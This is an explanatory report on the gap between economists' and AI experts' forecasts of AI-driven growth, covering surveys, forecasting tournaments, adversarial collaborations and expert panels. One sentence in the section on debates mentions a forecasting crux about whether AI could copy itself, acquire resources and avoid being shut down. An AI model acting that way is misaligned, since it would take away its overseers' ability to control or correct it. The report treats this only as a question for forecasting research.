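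The forecasts also cover different periods. Goldman Sachs' ten-year period begins only after most businesses have adopted AI, and its analysts note that past productivity booms started about 20 years after the original breakthrough. Someone could accept their figure of 1.5 points and still expect almost no extra growth this decade.

Some entries aren't predictions. Korinek and Suh, for example, don't say how likely their 20-year scenario is. Acemoglu does make a prediction, but he gives 0.07 points as an upper limit and expects the gain to be smaller.

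The economists' agreement is also weaker evidence than the number of papers suggests, because several papers share methods or inputs. The IMF and ECB forecasts both use Acemoglu's method, and the IMF's also uses nearly the same inputs. The BIS economists assumed AI's effect on productivity rather than estimating it. They used 1.5 points a year, based partly on Goldman Sachs' figure, and calculated what this would do to GDP.

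Still, these differences explain only a small part of the range. Even after the adjustments for total growth and TFP, GATE's figure is more than 200 times Acemoglu's.

### Cunningham's explanation

Cunningham, whom Karger and colleagues quote, concludes that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics." He thinks forecasters differ mainly over how fast AI will improve. He considers three economic questions less important: how much AI affects the economy now, how quickly it will spread, and how easily services produced by AI can replace those produced by people.

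The forecasts partly support his view. In Acemoglu's forecast, AI affects less than 5% of tasks within ten years, while in GATE it can do most tasks within two decades. But GATE also makes an economic assumption, that investment in computing will rise about 50-fold. A single growth figure can't show how much of the gap comes from each kind of assumption, so someone has to ask the same people about both AI and the economy.

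### A survey that asked about both

Karger and colleagues ran their survey between October 2025 and February 2026. They contacted 4,866 economists and AI experts, of whom 147 (3%) completed it. After removing people who didn't meet their criteria, they had 69 economists and 52 AI experts. Of the AI experts, 27 came from AI companies and 25 from policy research. They also surveyed 401 of the 1,395 members of the public they invited and 38 of 54 superforecasters, who have records of unusually accurate predictions in forecasting tournaments.

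The survey took eight hours on average, which probably contributed to the low response rate among experts. The pay of $100 an hour may have appealed more to junior researchers. Of the 69 economists who took part, only 26% had more than 20 years' experience, compared with 57% of the pool they were invited from. Only 35% were in North America, compared with 55% of the pool. Two came from a separate list of well-known economists, such as Nobel laureates.

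To correct for this, the researchers gave more weight to economists from the underrepresented regions and levels of experience. The weighting made little difference to most results, but it lowered one long-term growth forecast from 4% to 3.5%. Weighting can't correct for differences in opinion between participants and nonparticipants with similar careers.

Respondents read descriptions of three possible levels of AI capability at the end of 2030. The table gives some of the abilities in each.

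| | Slow progress | Moderate progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freelance software jobs | AI can do about half of those that take a person eight hours | AI can do almost all of those that take up to five days | No human freelancer does better than AI |
| Research | AI writes literature reviews as well as a capable PhD student | AI laboratories with human assistants quickly improve existing technologies | AI does years of research in days, weeks or months |
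| Novels | People have to rewrite them heavily | Publishers can release them after normal editing | They are good enough to win a major prize |
| Household robots | They load dishwashers in some homes, slowly and with occasional help | They do it in any US home as well as most people | They do it in any home in the world, and fix the plumbing if necessary |

An ability counts only if the computing costs no more than a professional would have earned in 2025 for the same amount of time. AI must usually also be at least as reliable as professionals. For example, if a paralegal earns $30 an hour, an AI model that spends two hours on a court filing can use at most $60 of computing. A model that produces an excellent filing for $500 doesn't qualify, and neither does one that invents legal precedents more often than a paralegal would.

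The scenarios cover only capability, so respondents had to judge for themselves how quickly firms would adopt it.

### What the respondents expect

Respondents estimated the probability that a panel of experts at the end of 2030 would choose each scenario as the best description of AI at that time. The table shows averages from Karger and colleagues and the median probability of the rapid scenario. The last column leaves out the lowest and highest quarters of each group.

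| Group | Slow (average) | Moderate or rapid (average) | Rapid (median) | Rapid (middle half of respondents) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 39% | 61% | 10% | 7% to 20% |
| AI experts | 38% | 62% | 15% | 5% to 20% |
| Superforecasters | 45% | 55% | 10% | 5% to 15% |
| General public | 41% | 59% | 19% | 5% to 25% |

Economists and AI experts make very similar forecasts. On average, economists gave the rapid scenario a 14% chance. Forecasts vary much more within each group than between them. For example, a quarter of economists gave the slow scenario a 17% chance or less, and another quarter gave it at least 60%.

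Respondents then forecast growth and labor force participation, first overall and then under each scenario. The table shows the median for each group. For growth, "2030" means the yearly average from 2025 through 2029, and for participation it means the rate at the start of 2030. "2050" is defined the same way.

| | Economists | AI experts | Superforecasters | General public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
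| Growth, 2030, overall | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.4% |
| Growth, 2030, rapid scenario | 3.3% | 3.7% | 3.7% | 3.5% |
| Growth, 2050, overall | 2.5% | 3.0% | 2.5% | 2.8% |
| Growth, 2050, rapid scenario | 3.5% | 5.3% | 4.0% | 4.5% |
| Participation, 2030, overall | 61.0% | 61.1% | 62.0% | 62.0% |
| Participation, 2030, rapid scenario | 59.1% | 60.0% | 59.0% | 60.6% |
| Participation, 2050, overall | 58.3% | 60.0% | 58.2% | 60.0% |
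| Participation, 2050, rapid scenario | 55.0% | 54.0% | 54.6% | 57.7% |

The economists expect substantial progress in AI but forecast growth of only 2.5%, because they don't expect even very capable AI to change growth much by 2030. Their median growth forecasts for that year are 2% in the slow scenario, 2.6% in the moderate one and 3.3% in the rapid one. Weighted by the average probabilities they gave the scenarios, these come to almost exactly 2.5%, which matches their overall forecast.

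Their written explanations mostly mention delays in adoption, shortages of energy and chips, and problems unrelated to AI, such as trade wars and an aging population. Karger and colleagues found that the fifth of respondents with the highest growth forecasts tended to expect AI to cause scientific breakthroughs that would outweigh such problems.

The economists' rapid scenario would still be a large change. US growth averaged about 4% a year from 1951 to 1973. The participation rate was 62.6% at the start of 2025 and hasn't been near 55% in modern times. By 2050, participation is 4.2 percentage points lower in the rapid scenario than in the slow one. That difference equals about 11 million of today's adults. The researchers round it to 10 million and describe it as lost jobs. But some of these people might have stopped working because they could afford to, and the calculation doesn't distinguish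 them from people who couldn't find work.

Every group's median forecast is far below 30%, but a minority expects much higher growth than the medians suggest. In the rapid scenario, the top quarter of AI experts forecast growth of 10% or more by 2050, while the top quarter of economists forecast 4.5% or more.

### How to separate the two kinds of disagreement

People can reach different growth forecasts because they disagree about AI or about its effect on the economy. Here are two imaginary pairs of forecasters.

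| Forecaster | Chance of rapid AI | Growth with rapid AI | Growth otherwise | Overall forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10% | 6% | 2% | 2.4% |
| Ben | 50% | 6% | 2% | 4.0% |
| Cara | 30% | 3% | 2% | 2.3% |
| Dan | 30% | 10% | 2% | 4.4% |

Ana and Ben disagree only about AI. If they learned whether rapid AI was coming, they would make the same forecast. Cara and Dan disagree only about the economy. If they learned that rapid AI was coming, the gap between their forecasts would grow from 2.1 points to 7.

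Real forecasters differ in both ways, and each is also unsure of their own forecast. Karger and colleagues separated these sources of variation with a variance decomposition. Variance is the average squared distance of a set of numbers from their mean, which measures how spread out they are.

Each respondent gave a middle estimate of growth, a low figure with a 10% chance that growth would fall below it, and a high figure with a 10% chance that growth would exceed it. The researchers fitted a bell curve to each respondent's estimates. They then calculated how much growth would vary if someone randomly picked a scenario, weighted by the respondents' probabilities, then a respondent, then a growth rate from that respondent's curve. Respondents gave these ranges only for their overall forecast and the rapid scenario, so the researchers combined the slow and moderate scenarios into one and inferred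 its mean and variance from the other answers.

The spread has four sources. Two are uncertainty in a single forecaster's mind, about which scenario will happen and about growth within each scenario. The other two are disagreements between forecasters:

disagreement about AI = variance of the probabilities of rapid AI × (difference in average growth between the scenarios)²

disagreement about the economy = variance of the growth forecasts within each scenario, averaged over the scenarios

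Ana's and Ben's probabilities are each 20 points from their average of 30%, so the variance is 0.2², or 0.04. Growth differs by four points between the scenarios, so their disagreement about AI is 0.04 × 4², or 0.64, and their disagreement about the economy is zero. With rapid AI, Cara's and Dan's forecasts are each 3.5 points from their average of 6.5%, so the variance is 12.25. Rapid AI has a 30% chance, and they agree about growth without it, so their disagreement about the economy is 0.3 × 12.25, or about 3.7.

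The method can therefore detect either kind of disagreement. In an example from the paper's appendix, one forecaster gives the rapid scenario a 40% probability and another gives it 10%, but their growth forecasts within each scenario are fairly close. Disagreement about AI accounts for 11% of the total variance and disagreement about the economy for 3%.

The economists' real forecasts gave the opposite result.

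| Source of the spread among economists | Growth, 2030 | Growth, 2050 | Participation, 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each forecaster's uncertainty about the outcome within a scenario | 78.7% | 75.3% | 56.7% |
| Each forecaster's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% | 5.0% | 3.5% |
| Disagreement about the outcome within a scenario | 16.1% | 19.4% | 39.7% |
| Disagreement about the chance of rapid AI | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.2% |

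For growth in 2030, about 84% of the spread comes from each forecaster's own uncertainty. This part can't help decide whether Cunningham is right, because an economist who thinks growth could be anywhere between 1% and 4% isn't disagreeing with anyone. Nearly all of the remaining 16.4% is disagreement between forecasters about growth within a given scenario. AI experts, superforecasters and the public show the same pattern.

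### Does this refute Cunningham?

The survey contradicts him on one important point, because economists who read the same description of AI still disagree about its effects. In the rapid scenario, the middle half of their growth forecasts for 2030 runs from 2.9% to 4.5%. Growth forecasts are slightly higher among economists who think rapid AI is more likely than most of their colleagues do, but the two groups' forecasts overlap heavily. In a separate expert panel in February 2026, economists gave the rapid scenario about twice the probability, but their growth forecasts were similar.

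The tiny share attributed to disagreement about AI is much less convincing, because several features of the survey and the calculation reduce that share or increase the share attributed to disagreement about the economy.

#### What counts as disagreement about the economy

Some of the disagreement within scenarios has nothing to do with AI. One economist may expect lower growth than another because she expects less immigration. In the slow scenario, the middle half of economists' growth forecasts for 2030 runs from 1.5% to 2.2%. About two-thirds of the measured disagreement about the economy in 2030 comes from the combined slow and moderate scenario. For labor force participation in 2050, the share is about four-fifths, and much of that could be disagreement about aging. A better test would compare how much higher each economist expects growth to be in the rapid scenario than in the slow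 one.

The growth forecasts differ more in scenarios where AI improves faster. The middle half of forecasts spans 0.7 percentage points in the slow scenario and 1.6 in the rapid one, which suggests that economists disagree about AI's effects as well as about ordinary growth.

Because the calculation combines the slow and moderate scenarios, it also counts disagreement about which of the two is more likely as disagreement about the economy rather than about AI. Opinions differ most on the slow scenario, but the misclassification probably matters little. An economist who gives the slow scenario 60% instead of 17%, and lowers the moderate scenario's probability to match, reduces her growth forecast by only about a quarter of a point if she accepts the median forecast for each scenario.

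Respondents may also have interpreted the "rapid" scenario differently. It includes software, science, creative work and robots, and one person might picture AI that only just meets the description while another pictures AI far beyond it. Karger and colleagues think this had a limited effect. Respondents who departed from the description in their written answers mostly did so in the same way, by assuming better AI for mental work and slower progress in robotics.

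The problem is greater for 2050, because the scenarios describe AI only in 2030. One respondent might assume that AI progress stops soon after that, and another that it continues for 20 years. Their growth forecasts for 2050 would then differ because of their beliefs about AI, but the calculation would count the difference as disagreement about the economy.

The calculation also gives economic disagreement more weight than it has in people's overall forecasts. The variance of Cara's and Dan's overall forecasts is only 1.1, but the method assigns 3.7 to their disagreement because it counts the full seven-point difference 30% of the time instead of first multiplying the difference by 30%. If economists' forecasts for the two scenarios were unrelated, correcting for this would lower the 16.1% in the table to roughly 10%, which is still far more than 0.3%.

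#### Why disagreement about AI looks so small

Disagreement about the chance of rapid AI makes growth forecasts differ only if forecasters expect rapid AI to change growth. The shares in the table imply that economists' average growth forecast for 2030 is only about one percentage point higher in the rapid scenario than in the other two combined. The formula squares this difference, so if it were four points, as it is for Ana and Ben, disagreement about AI would be 16 times as large. If nothing else changed, it would then account for nearly a quarter of all disagreement.

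The wording of the 2030 question makes a small difference more likely. The growth period ends at the start of 2030, while the scenarios describe AI at the end of that year. Some of the five years had also passed before anyone answered. If growth is 2% for four years and jumps to 10% in 2029, the average is only about 3.6%, close to the median AI expert's forecast in the rapid scenario. Someone who expects explosive growth to have begun by then could therefore still forecast 3.6% for the period.

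The survey also displayed past growth rates prominently next to the questions, which Karger and colleagues acknowledge may have kept forecasts too close to history. A forecaster who ignored past growth would probably do worse. But if the display pulled everyone's answers for the rapid scenario toward 2% or 3%, it reduced both the gap between scenarios and the disagreement within them. It's hard to say which would have grown more without the display.

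Something similar may have happened to the probabilities. Before answering, respondents saw that an earlier panel had given the slow, moderate and rapid scenarios about 30%, 48% and 22% on average. The economists gave the moderate scenario 47% on average. They may have reached that figure independently, but people who are unsure often stay close to a number they have just seen. If the economists did this, they would appear to agree more about AI than they do.

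The researchers also excluded economists whose answers were inconsistent. According to the appendix, this removed 7% of them from the calculation for growth in 2030 and 16% for 2050. Answers could be inconsistent if someone gave rapid AI progress a high probability and expected it to have an unusual effect on growth, but gave a narrow range for growth overall. The calculation may therefore leave out some of the economists whose growth forecasts depend most on AI progress.

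Finally, the researchers limited the effect of extreme answers by counting growth above 10% as 10%. If Dan expected 30% growth with rapid AI, the cap would reduce his difference from Cara from 27 percentage points to seven, which hides disagreement about the economy. The cap also brings the average for the rapid scenario closer to the averages for the other scenarios, which hides disagreement about AI. It doesn't clearly favor either explanation, but it makes the survey a poor guide to disputes about explosive growth. The cap doesn't affect the medians.

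#### Who is missing from the survey

Cunningham's claim is mainly about the gap between typical economists and people who expect growth of up to 30%. The decomposition mostly covers disagreement among economists, and few people with extreme expectations took part in the survey. The researchers sent about 2,200 invitations, including some duplicates, to staff at AI companies, but only 27 of those staff were in the sample. The researchers acknowledge that the survey may have missed the industry's most extreme views.

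The survey therefore can't show why Acemoglu and Epoch AI differ. Most of its forecasts fall between 2% and 5%, and the main source of disagreement within that range may not be the main source of the gap between 2% and 30%.

### Why both disagreements matter

It may also be impossible to assign each explanation a fixed share of the gap, because their effects multiply. The growth someone expects from AI is roughly the chance they give to rapid AI progress multiplied by the growth they think it would add. The economists' median forecast for 2050 is 1.5 percentage points higher in the rapid scenario than in the slow one. Suppose an AI researcher thinks rapid progress has a 70% chance and would add 20 points. The table shows the expected gain for each combination of beliefs, leaving out the moderate scenario.

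| | Rapid AI adds 1.5 points | Rapid AI adds 20 points |
|---|---|---|
| 14% chance of rapid AI | 0.2 points | 2.8 points |
| 70% chance of rapid AI | 1.1 points | 14 points |

The economist forecasts 0.2 points and the researcher forecasts 14. If the economist adopted the researcher's view of AI but kept her own view of the economy, her forecast would rise only to 1.1 points, or to 1.5 if she were certain of rapid AI. If she instead adopted the researcher's view of the economy and kept her own view of AI, her forecast would rise to 2.8 points.

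In this example, the economic disagreement is the larger of the two, but neither alone explains the gap. The economist might reply that she expects only 1.5 points because the scenario doesn't cover AI after 2030. If so, a description of much more capable AI in 2050 could change her forecast, and Cunningham would be closer to the truth than the survey suggests. If she would still expect only a point or two even then, she disagrees with the researcher about adoption, bottlenecks and what people would buy, and better AI models alone wouldn't resolve that.

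## Why has debate between the two sides changed so few minds?

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), a nonprofit that studies how people make predictions, has twice paid people to discuss disagreements similar to the one between an economist who expects AI to add one or two percentage points to growth and a researcher who expects it to add 20. Both times, the two sides finished about as far apart as they started.

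### A tournament that rewarded persuasion

The first attempt, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, ran from June to October 2022. For one question, participants estimated how likely the world economy was to grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100. That rate is half the usual threshold for explosive growth.

According to Asterisk's *Why can’t technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026), FRI rewarded participants for explaining their reasoning clearly and shared their arguments with everyone. It also rewarded them for predicting the other group's answers, since someone who understands why AI experts expect fast growth should be better at guessing their forecast.

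| Chance of growth above 15% before 2100 | At the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Median superforecaster | 5% | 2.5% |
| Median AI expert | 25% | 25% |

The AI experts' figure went from five times the superforecasters' to ten times. Asterisk reports 12 times, perhaps from unrounded figures. It also describes all 80 experts in the tournament as AI experts, but some specialized in other risks, such as those from biotechnology.

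The fall from 5% to 2.5% may not mean much. According to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, superforecasters surveyed after the tournament gave a 3.75% chance of such growth by 2070. A forecaster can't, without contradiction, give a higher chance by 2070 than by 2100, so the medians probably depend on who answered and how FRI asked. The evidence that the groups failed to converge is stronger than the evidence that they moved apart.

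### Two months of arguing in pairs

Participants in the tournament had dozens of questions to answer, so they may never have engaged properly with the arguments about AI. To test this, FRI organized an adversarial collaboration in April and May 2023, in which people who disagreed worked together to find out why. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report the results in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. The main question was whether AI would cause human extinction or an irreversible collapse of civilization by 2100, so the project is only indirectly relevant to growth.

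The researchers recruited 11 skeptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people concerned about AI, mostly AI risk researchers. The typical skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the typical concerned participant spent 31. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group, and the two tried to summarize each other's views.

In a final survey, both groups listed the best arguments for each side, and the lists largely matched. For example, the skeptics argued that extinction would require many things to go wrong and that killing everyone is hard, and the concerned group listed both among the skeptics' arguments. Some participants still felt that the other side had misunderstood them, but the groups can't have disagreed mainly because they didn't know each other's arguments.

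The skeptics' median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Debate accounted for little of even this small convergence. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts, three said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously.

Participants also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers by 2030 would change their forecasts. The researchers and participants came up with about 250 ideas and collected forecasts on 33 of them. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The researchers averaged the effects of a yes and a no, weighted by how likely participants thought each was. For a typical pair from opposite groups, learning the answer would on average narrow the gap from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5,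 about 5%.

Debate was partly bound to change few minds, because a consistent forecaster's probability today must equal the average of the probabilities she expects to hold later. Someone who gives an event a 0.1% chance can't expect more than a 10% chance of rising to 1%, because 10% of 1% is already 0.1%. Likewise, a superforecaster who gives fast growth a 2.5% chance can't think it more than 10% likely that evidence will bring her to the AI experts' 25%. One unlikely result could still change her mind completely.

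The groups also wanted different evidence. The skeptics' best cruxes, or questions whose answers would most change their minds, were mostly about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power, while the concerned group's were about research on making AI safe. AI's near-term economic effects weren't a strong crux, though they might be in a project about growth.

Both groups thought it likely (a median probability of 90% for the skeptics and 88% for the concerned) that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of cognitive work. But the concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the skeptics' was 2450. The skeptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, while the concerned group reasoned from the many species that died out after humans arrived.

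### Weak arguments and strong starting beliefs

In the Asterisk essay, a skeptic who has debated explosive growth for years gives a simple explanation: "Our arguments are weak." Weak evidence shouldn't change people's minds much, so they mostly keep their starting beliefs, which come from a lifetime of experience that has little to do with AI.

Bayes' rule shows how much a piece of evidence should change a belief:

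new odds = old odds × (chance of seeing the evidence if fast growth is coming ÷ chance of seeing it if not)

Suppose a study reports a result that is twice as likely if fast growth is coming as it is otherwise. A superforecaster who gives fast growth a 2.5% chance, or odds of 1 to 39, moves to odds of 2 to 39, or about 5%. An AI expert who gives it a 25% chance, or odds of 1 to 3, moves to odds of 2 to 3, or 40%. Both have responded correctly to the same study, yet the gap between them has grown from 22.5 percentage points to about 35.

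| How many times likelier the evidence is if fast growth is coming | Superforecaster | AI expert | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No evidence yet | 2.5% | 25% | 22.5 points |
| 2 | 5% | 40% | 35 points |
| 10 | 20% | 77% | 57 points |
| 100 | 72% | 97% | 25 points |
| 1,000 | 96.2% | 99.7% | 3.5 points |

Evidence for fast growth has to be very strong to bring these two forecasts closer together, but weaker evidence against it is enough. For example, a result half as likely under fast growth as without it would lower the forecasts to 1.3% and 14%.

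The essay's example of a weak argument is Jones and Tonetti's model, in which growth heads toward infinity under some assumptions and stays ordinary under others. The model gives readers who doubt the assumptions behind explosive growth little reason to change their minds. Clancy took the skeptical side in a 2023 debate with Besiroglu, even though he accepts in *Does Advanced AI Lead to 10x Faster Economic Growth?* that some fairly mainstream growth models imply explosive growth.

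Alma Mater's *Why Economists and AI Experts Disagree About the Future* summarizes another argument, which Besiroglu gave at a Stanford seminar. A $50,000 chip performs about as many calculations per second as a human brain. If its software were as efficient as a brain, the chip could produce as much economic value in a year as a person does, and the economy could double its productive capacity annually. This will persuade someone who expects such software soon, but a skeptic will say that supposing software this efficient assumes most of what is in dispute.

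The starting beliefs depend partly on which period of history people look at, and no benchmark result can settle which period is the better guide. Besiroglu cited a survey in which leading growth economists expected about 2% growth a year for the next century, and most gave 90% ranges of 1% to 4%. That is a natural forecast for someone who starts from the steady growth since the Second World War. Besiroglu argued in the 2023 Asterisk debate that the historical precedents for faster growth rule out a very low starting probability.

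Different starting beliefs may not be the whole explanation. The superforecasters' move from 5% to 2.5% roughly halved their odds. If the AI experts had treated the same arguments as equally strong evidence, their forecast would have fallen from 25% to about 14%, but it stayed at 25%. Unless the superforecasters' shift was noise, the groups also disagreed about what the arguments showed. Rosenberg and colleagues found a similar difference in 2023, when the concerned group gave more weight to theoretical arguments with many steps.

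People may also distrust each other's judgment. *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* describes Robert Aumann's result that rational people can't disagree if they share the same starting beliefs, know each other's current beliefs, and know that everyone is rational. Participants in FRI's projects knew a lot about each other's forecasts, so those who still disagreed must have had different starting beliefs or doubted someone's reasoning. One of the most informative cruxes for each group was whether its own peers would change their minds.

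### Could something else explain it?

Part of the gap comes from how participants were chosen. For its 2023 project, FRI deliberately chose people who disagreed. The 2022 tournament compared AI experts with superforecasters, who aren't necessarily economists. In Karger and colleagues' later survey, all three groups had similar median growth forecasts. Faster, Please!'s *AI's phony war?* likewise observes that most of the divide vanishes when both sides have to make forecasts, "except where it matters most". The choice of participants can explain why the groups started so far apart, but not why the same people barely changed their minds after months of discussion.

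People in other fields also often change their minds only slightly. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations reported that someone's beliefs had changed, 24% reported no change, and 41% said it was complicated.

Different definitions explain some disagreements, but not this one. In the survey after the tournament, superforecasters gave a 13% chance of AGI by 2070, defined as cheap AI that can fully replace human labor or an equally profound transformation. That is more than three times the chance they gave to growth above 15%, so the choice of definition matters. But the tournament's growth question specified a number, which left much less room for confusion. In Karger and colleagues' variance decomposition, economists also disagreed about growth within the same AI scenario.

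A better explanation is that the answers take so long to arrive. Nobody will know for decades whether growth exceeds 15% before 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports known outcomes for only 38 of the 172 questions. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, also from the institute, found that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall on those 38, so neither group has much reason to defer to the other. This supports the explanation about starting beliefs, since arguments are weak evidence partly because so few of their predictions can be checked yet.

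If the two sides disagree mainly because evidence arrives late, their opinions should converge as it accumulates. According to AI Frontiers, some of that evidence should come soon, because the growth forecasts rest on three assumptions that people can already test. But Potlogea and Ho saw no convergence in June 2025, and the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (2026) still called the debate polarized in December 2026. Better AI may not be enough to bring agreement, since Moll and Imas, for example, expect explosive progress in AI capabilities but not explosive economic growth.

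### What two opposing camps agree on

Two widely read works from April 2025 make nearly opposite predictions. In *AI 2027*, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and others describe how AI could automate AI research and transform the world within a few years. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will change the economy gradually, as electricity and the internet did.

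That July, some of the authors spent two days at a workshop looking for strong disagreements about the near future, and were surprised to find none. They and the AI researcher Nicholas Carlini then wrote a joint statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in Asterisk. They define "strong AGI" as AI that can do virtually everything people can, just as well but faster and cheaper.

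| | Both sides | *AI 2027* | *AI as Normal Technology* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong AGI | Probably not before 2029 | More likely than not within a decade | Not soon, because it requires slow learning in the real world |
| Benchmarks | AI could saturate most existing ones by 2027 or 2028 | Some are important evidence about automating AI research | High scores don't mean AI can easily automate the work |
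| Reliability | AI may still fail at booking a flight in 2029 | Such flaws will probably disappear within ten years | Fixing them will take much longer |
| Importance | At least as big as the internet | Soon more important than any earlier technology | Similar to earlier general-purpose technologies |

The two sides also agree that strong AGI would not be a normal technology if it arrived within a decade. Their dispute is therefore mostly about whether and when it will arrive.

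Their agreement about the next few years also makes it harder for either side to persuade the other. If both views make it about equally likely that AI will saturate today's benchmarks, then by Bayes' rule saturation should barely change anyone's mind. *AI 2027* had already pushed back its forecasts for other reasons. Between April and the joint statement, events and a better forecasting model moved its median dates for strong AGI from 2028, 2031 and 2031 to 2030, 2035 and 2033.

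People on both sides can sign a broad statement without coming any closer to agreement. *AI’s economic reckoning* reports that more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, signed a 2026 statement that AI "could drive an unprecedented transformation of our economy". Someone who gives this a 2.5% chance could sign it as honestly as someone who gives it 25%. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, distinguishes where AI is heading from how fast and far it will go. People who agree about the direction can still disagree about the speed and extent.

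### Do high scores mean AI can do the job?

Narayanan and Kapoor think current benchmarks have poor construct validity, which means they don't measure what people take them to measure. An AI model might be better than any person at fixing the software bugs in SWE-bench, a popular programming benchmark, and still be unable to replace a software engineer. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years.

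*AI 2027* accepts that benchmark scores overstate how useful AI is in practice, but considers the gap smaller than the other side does. It treats RE-Bench and HCAST, two sets of tasks from METR, as important evidence of how close AI is to automating AI research.

There is good evidence of a gap between benchmark scores and performance on real work. GPT-5.5, for example, scored 85% on GDPval but 6% on the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects. For forecasts, however, it matters more whether the gap is growing. Naam calculated that benchmarks imply a time horizon 33 times as long as the one he found for real research at OpenAI. If that ratio stayed the same and horizons doubled every four months, real work would lag behind the benchmarks by about five doublings, or 20 months. A delay that short would do little to weaken the argument of *AI 2027*.

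Narayanan and Kapoor's view is right only if the ratio keeps growing or many jobs depend on abilities that benchmarks don't test at all. Naam's finding that OpenAI's horizon on real tasks grew slowly gives them some support, but it covers only four months. The people who wrote the joint statement are developing measures that could show earlier which side is right.

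## What do joint forecasting panels expect, and how accurate have they been?

Most of the predictions that economists and AI researchers argue about can't be checked for years. FRI therefore started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025. It asks the same people for new forecasts about once a month, including some it can check within a year. So far, panel members have mostly underestimated how fast AI would improve on tests. Most of their economic forecasts can't be checked for years.

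### Who sits on the panel and what they answer

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the first three surveys. The 339 experts who took part were 76 computer scientists, 76 employees of AI companies, 68 economists and 119 policy researchers. FRI also surveys 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public.

People who agree to fill in long surveys may not be typical. About 28% of the experts who responded had ties to effective altruism, a movement in which concern about AI risk is common, compared with 14% of those invited. Of those who responded, 8% worked at a leading AI company, compared with 18% of those invited. Murphy and colleagues weighted the answers to correct for these differences and gave each of the four fields equal weight, which barely changed the results.

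On most questions, members give a middle estimate, a low figure that they think the result has a 25% chance of falling below, and a high figure that they think it has a 25% chance of exceeding. FRI shows them past data and tells them how it will decide the answer. It also rewards accuracy with scoring rules under which forecasters do best by reporting what they believe. Under one such rule, the penalty is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who believes an event has a 70% chance can expect a penalty of 0.21 if she reports 70%, but 0.25 if she reports 90%.

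Precise rules for judging forecasts prevent arguments about who was right, but they can exclude events that seem relevant. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, panel members predicted when the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds. In June 2026, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The suspension didn't count because Anthropic had already released the models.

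One of LEAP's best-known results came from an easily misread question, which asked experts what share of panel members would choose the rapid scenario in 2030 as the best description of AI. The average expert answered 23%. FRI first reported this as a 23% chance of rapid AI progress by 2030. But someone who is certain that progress will be moderate, and expects 23% of her colleagues to call it rapid, would also answer 23%. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* recommends asking for the probability directly as well. FRI corrected its wording but maintained that the problem didn't affect its main findings.

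### What repeated questions add

In mid-2025 and again in spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-level scale. Credit cards are at level 7, electricity is at 8, agriculture is at 9 and the rise of humans is at 10. FRI's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* compares the answers of people who took part both times.

| Group | Average level, 2025 | Average level, 2026 |
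|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 |
| General public | 7.18 | 7.25 |

The gap between experts and superforecasters halved in nine months, from 0.36 levels to 0.17. That is more convergence than FRI achieved with its two debate projects, though on a different question. Because the same people answered both surveys, the narrowing suggests that opinions changed rather than the mix of respondents. The averages don't show how much individual forecasts moved in both directions, with 15% of participants raising theirs by more than one level and 11% lowering theirs by as much.

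### What the panel expects

The table shows median forecasts from three surveys between November 2025 and July 2026.

| Forecast | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Longest 80% time horizon by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours |
| Year the 80% time horizon reaches eight hours | 2030 | 2028 |
| Year most panel members agree AGI exists, if they do before 2100 | 2050 | 2047 |
| Capacity of the world's largest data centers, end of 2030 | 92 gigawatts | 86 gigawatts |
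| Share of new hires at 15 top technology companies with a year's experience or less, 2040 | 7.8% | 10% |
| Monthly payment US chatbot users would want for giving up AI, 2026 | $450 | $450 |

To count as AGI, an AI system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the tasks, at no more than five times the cost. The 2050 date applies only if most of the panel agrees before 2100 that AGI exists, and the median expert gives that an 80% chance. The overall chance by 2050 is therefore about 40% (80% × 50%), not 50%.

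Murphy and colleagues report that the median expert expected generative AI to assist with 18% of US work hours by 2030, up from about 4% in late 2024, while the public's median forecast was 10%. The survey showed respondents an older estimate of 2% as the starting point, so anyone who extrapolated from it may have forecast too low. Entry-level hiring at the top technology companies has already fallen from 15% in 2023 to 7%, and the median expert expects it to stay near that level. Some panel members attribute the decline to AI, and others to the wider economy.

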